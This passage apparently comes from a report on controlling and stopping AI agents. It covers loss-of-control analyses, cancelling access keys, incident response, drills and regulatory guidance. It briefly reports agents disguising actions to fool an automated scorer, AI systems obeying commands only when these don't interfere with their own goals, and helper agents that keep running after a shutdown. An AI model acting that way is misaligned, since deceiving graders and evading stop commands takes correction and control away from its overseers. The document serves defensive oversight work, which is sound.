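Suppose the supplier in the third case complains at 10:00, the message reaches a reviewer at 16:00, and a manager agrees to the pause at 17:00. The agent makes 42 payments in those seven hours. Checking only the off switch would not reveal either delay, because the switch works. Passing on complaints at once would prevent 36 of the payments, and letting the reviewer pause the agent without a manager's approval would prevent the other six.

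A command sent in time can also fail to reach the agent or have no effect. Carlucci and colleagues give the example of an access key that the agent stored earlier and that still works after the company changes the agent's permissions. To prevent this, the company would need to cancel old keys whenever it changes permissions.

Two studies have applied STPA to loss of control. Barrett and colleagues used it to catalogue the causes in a simple arrangement where people control a process that contains an AI system. In their off-switch example, the system has its own goals and obeys commands only when they don't interfere with those goals. They expect the timing and duration of commands to be especially problematic because AI systems can be much faster than the people controlling them. They demonstrated the catalogue on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats, but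 left out interactions between agents.

Carlucci and colleagues analysed a coding agent inside a typical leading AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. One of their eight hazards is an agent that works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. They require the system to detect this and slow the agent down, or hold back its output, until the overseers catch up. A language model proposed about 250 loss scenarios, which a second copy of the model grouped into 35 types. In several, a stop command comes too late because the warning waits in a queue or the company's procedure for approving the stop takes too long.

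Neither study measured how often any of this happens. Fillingham worked on both, so they are not fully independent. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They declined to rank the hazards because they had no data on how likely or severe each one is. STPA is a good way to find missing requirements, but it can't show which requirement matters most.

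A comparison of the safety policies that AI companies publish found that the policies identify who may expand a model's use before a full audit but not who may restrict it. A company whose agent makes purchases can easily check for the same gap. If the head of purchasing can raise the agent's spending limit, someone on duty should be able to lower it.

The other method was to look at how good controls weaken through ordinary use. If one team sets the permissions, the approval rules and the alarm thresholds, pressure to get more done can lead that team to loosen all three at once. Suppose three controls each miss 10% of faults. One fault in 1,000 gets past all three if they fail independently, but one in ten does if they all miss the same faults.

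### Stopping a group of agents

An agent can start other agents and give them parts of its work. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* argues that much current advice ignores this. It criticizes risk-management guidelines from the University of California, Berkeley, which recommend checkpoints after a certain number of tool calls or a certain time without supervision. The article argues that an agent has already made the decisions that matter by the time it reaches such a checkpoint, and that shutting down a parent agent doesn't stop the agents it has started or revoke the access keys it has given them.

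The first objection holds for checkpoints that count actions. A checkpoint after every 100 actions would, on average, come after the purchasing agent had made a payment. But the article goes too far in claiming that agents don't work in separate steps where someone could insert a checkpoint, because each tool call passes through a program before it takes effect, and the program can hold a payment until a person approves it. The Berkeley guidelines also include checkpoints for requests outside the agent's permitted scope, which software can apply before the action. Approving steps one by one doesn't solve the harder problem of a plan whose steps all look harmless on their own.

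The second objection is stronger. Suppose the purchasing agent has started five helpers, each with its own key to the ordering system. If a stop command reaches only the purchasing agent, all five helpers keep placing orders, and nobody may have a list of the helpers. Carlucci and colleagues describe the same failure, in which processes that an agent started keep running after it is shut down.

The best response is to cut off the agents' access rather than shut down the agents themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving every agent its own identity, keeping a register of all agents, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in it. They also recommend recording who passed authority to whom, so that an operator can cancel the keys of a parent agent and everything it started. If each key also expires after ten minutes unless a central server renews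 it, switching off the server will cut off every agent, including any helper that nobody remembered. At six payments an hour, the agents would make about one more payment before the last key expired.

This has drawbacks. If the central server breaks down, every agent stops, including those doing urgent work. Keys from outside suppliers may not expire at all. Cancelling a key also does not cancel an order that a helper has already placed or a task it has scheduled on another company's system.

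The article proposes prior approval for sensitive actions, limits on speed and spending, isolation of faulty agents, and rollback. These measures are sensible, but its author is promoting a catalogue of 48 controls and presents no tests of them.

### Responding to an incident

Gruetzemacher divides the response to a loss of control into containment, which keeps the harm from growing; threat neutralisation, which removes its cause; and recovery, which restores what people depend on. Lifting containment before removing the cause lets the same problem recur, as OpenAI found when it resumed its tests in July.

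If the purchasing agent pays the wrong accounts, the company can contain the fault by cancelling the agent's keys and asking the bank to hold recent payments. To neutralise the fault, staff have to delete false notes, cancel scheduled orders and check every helper. Recovery means recalling the money, paying the suppliers who are still owed, and restarting the agent. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a safe mode until someone has confirmed that the threat is gone. In safe mode, the purchasing agent could draft orders for a week while a person makes the payments.

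The paper, which is mainly about catastrophes, recommends different responses to accidents and to systems that deliberately resist control. An accident should trip automatic circuit breakers that people can reset quickly, because disconnecting the systems involved ends the trouble. If a system adapts to each countermeasure, people should escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have verified that lifting it is safe.

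The measures fall into three classes. Class 0 affects at most a single data centre. Class 1 restricts networks or computing infrastructure more widely. Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as power, and would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve Class 2 for cases where humanity is about to lose control altogether. Preparations like food reserves and backup power would reduce the harm and make leaders more willing to act in time.

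This scheme's weakness is that people have to know which kind of incident they face, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the paper. For example, OpenAI's agents disguised some of their actions, which looks adversarial, but many of them were trying to fool an automated scorer. A company can avoid this problem by stopping its agent automatically and requiring a person to restart it.

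A company also has to decide how serious the signs must be before it acts. The warning levels of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues depend partly on how many of seven signs appear together:

- scheming;
- manipulation;
- deception;
- self-preserving behaviour;
- unauthorised acquisition of resources;
- goal misgeneralisation;
- drift in the model or its behaviour.

Two signs in the same system point to level 3, and three in a single case point to level 4. The levels describe AI risk in general, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues left specific countermeasures to later publications. A company can adapt the idea by writing down its own responses in advance, so that nobody has to argue about them during an incident. For example, after one unauthorised action, reviewers might double their random checks. If the same fault appeared in a second place, the company would remove the agent's access to payments,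 and if the agent ignored a stop command, the company would cut off all its access.

### Running a drill

The institute of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues held two tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an invented incident, and found serious gaps in participants' understanding of the consequences. Such an exercise needs only a few hours and a meeting room, and it can reveal that nobody knows who may order a stop, though not whether the stop works.

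As a drill, the company could copy the purchasing agent and its five helpers and connect the copies to dummy accounts. One person plants false bank details in a supplier's record and, at a time nobody else knows, sends the alert a real monitor would send. The staff on duty then have to stop the agents and restore the records while an observer times them.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Pass mark | Invented result |
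|---|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | From the alert to the last action by any agent | 15 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Share of started agents stopped | Helpers that the first stop command halts, out of all helpers running | 100% | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Share of state restored | Records correctly restored, out of all internal records the fault changed | 100% | 190 of 200 (95%) |

The first pass mark depends on how much damage the company can tolerate. The agent takes 50 minutes to make five payments, so if the alarm needs 35 minutes to detect the fault, staff have 15 minutes left to stop it. In this drill, they gave the stop command after four minutes, but one helper kept working until someone cancelled its key 18 minutes later. An observer who stopped timing at the command would have recorded a pass, even though the helper ran past the 15-minute limit.

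The 95% in the last row is hard to interpret without a list of the ten missing records, which could be old delivery notes or the bank details of the company's ten largest suppliers. Staff should also check that the restored copy hasn't overwritten anyone's later work, and count recovered payments separately.

A copy may not reproduce every fault of the real system, such as a forgotten key that works only on the live accounts. The company should therefore sometimes stop the real agent at a quiet time and have its buyers take over for a day. Purchasing will be slower that day, but the drill also shows whether the buyers can still do the job. The company should repeat the drill after any major change to the model or its tools, and sometimes hold it at a weekend.

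Carlucci and colleagues recommend that AI developers regularly report the time from alert to intervention, the number of exceptions to their safety rules, and how long each exception has been in force. Developers would give the full figures to an auditor in confidence and publish only summaries, because the details could help an attacker.

### What official guidance requires

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released the joint guidance on 1 May with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the other partners. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Read literally, this rules out an agent that pays suppliers unsupervised, though one that compares prices and drafts orders might qualify. The guidance, as the AI company TinyFish quotes it, puts "resilience, reversibility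 and risk containment over efficiency gains". The agencies also suggest considering whether the organisation could use simpler automation instead or drop the task.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that they do want human approval where a mistake would be serious, such as before an agent deletes critical records. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice after an incident in which it saw signs of an agent pursuing its objective in an unintended way. The Digital Transformation Agency asks Australian government bodies to ensure people can intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions, but it accepts oversight by people either in the loop, where they approve actions, or on the loop, where they monitor the agent and can step in.

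Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Like the joint guidance, it is voluntary and recommends limiting an agent's tools and having people approve high-stakes or irreversible actions. It gives organisations more discretion to judge which tasks suit an agent, and puts more emphasis on the risk that reviewers will trust the agent too much.

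Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is binding law, but it covers only high-risk AI systems. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. The article doesn't specify how quickly the stop must work.

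The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that screens job applicants would have to comply from December 2027, while one that buys supplies for an ordinary warehouse would probably fall outside both groups.
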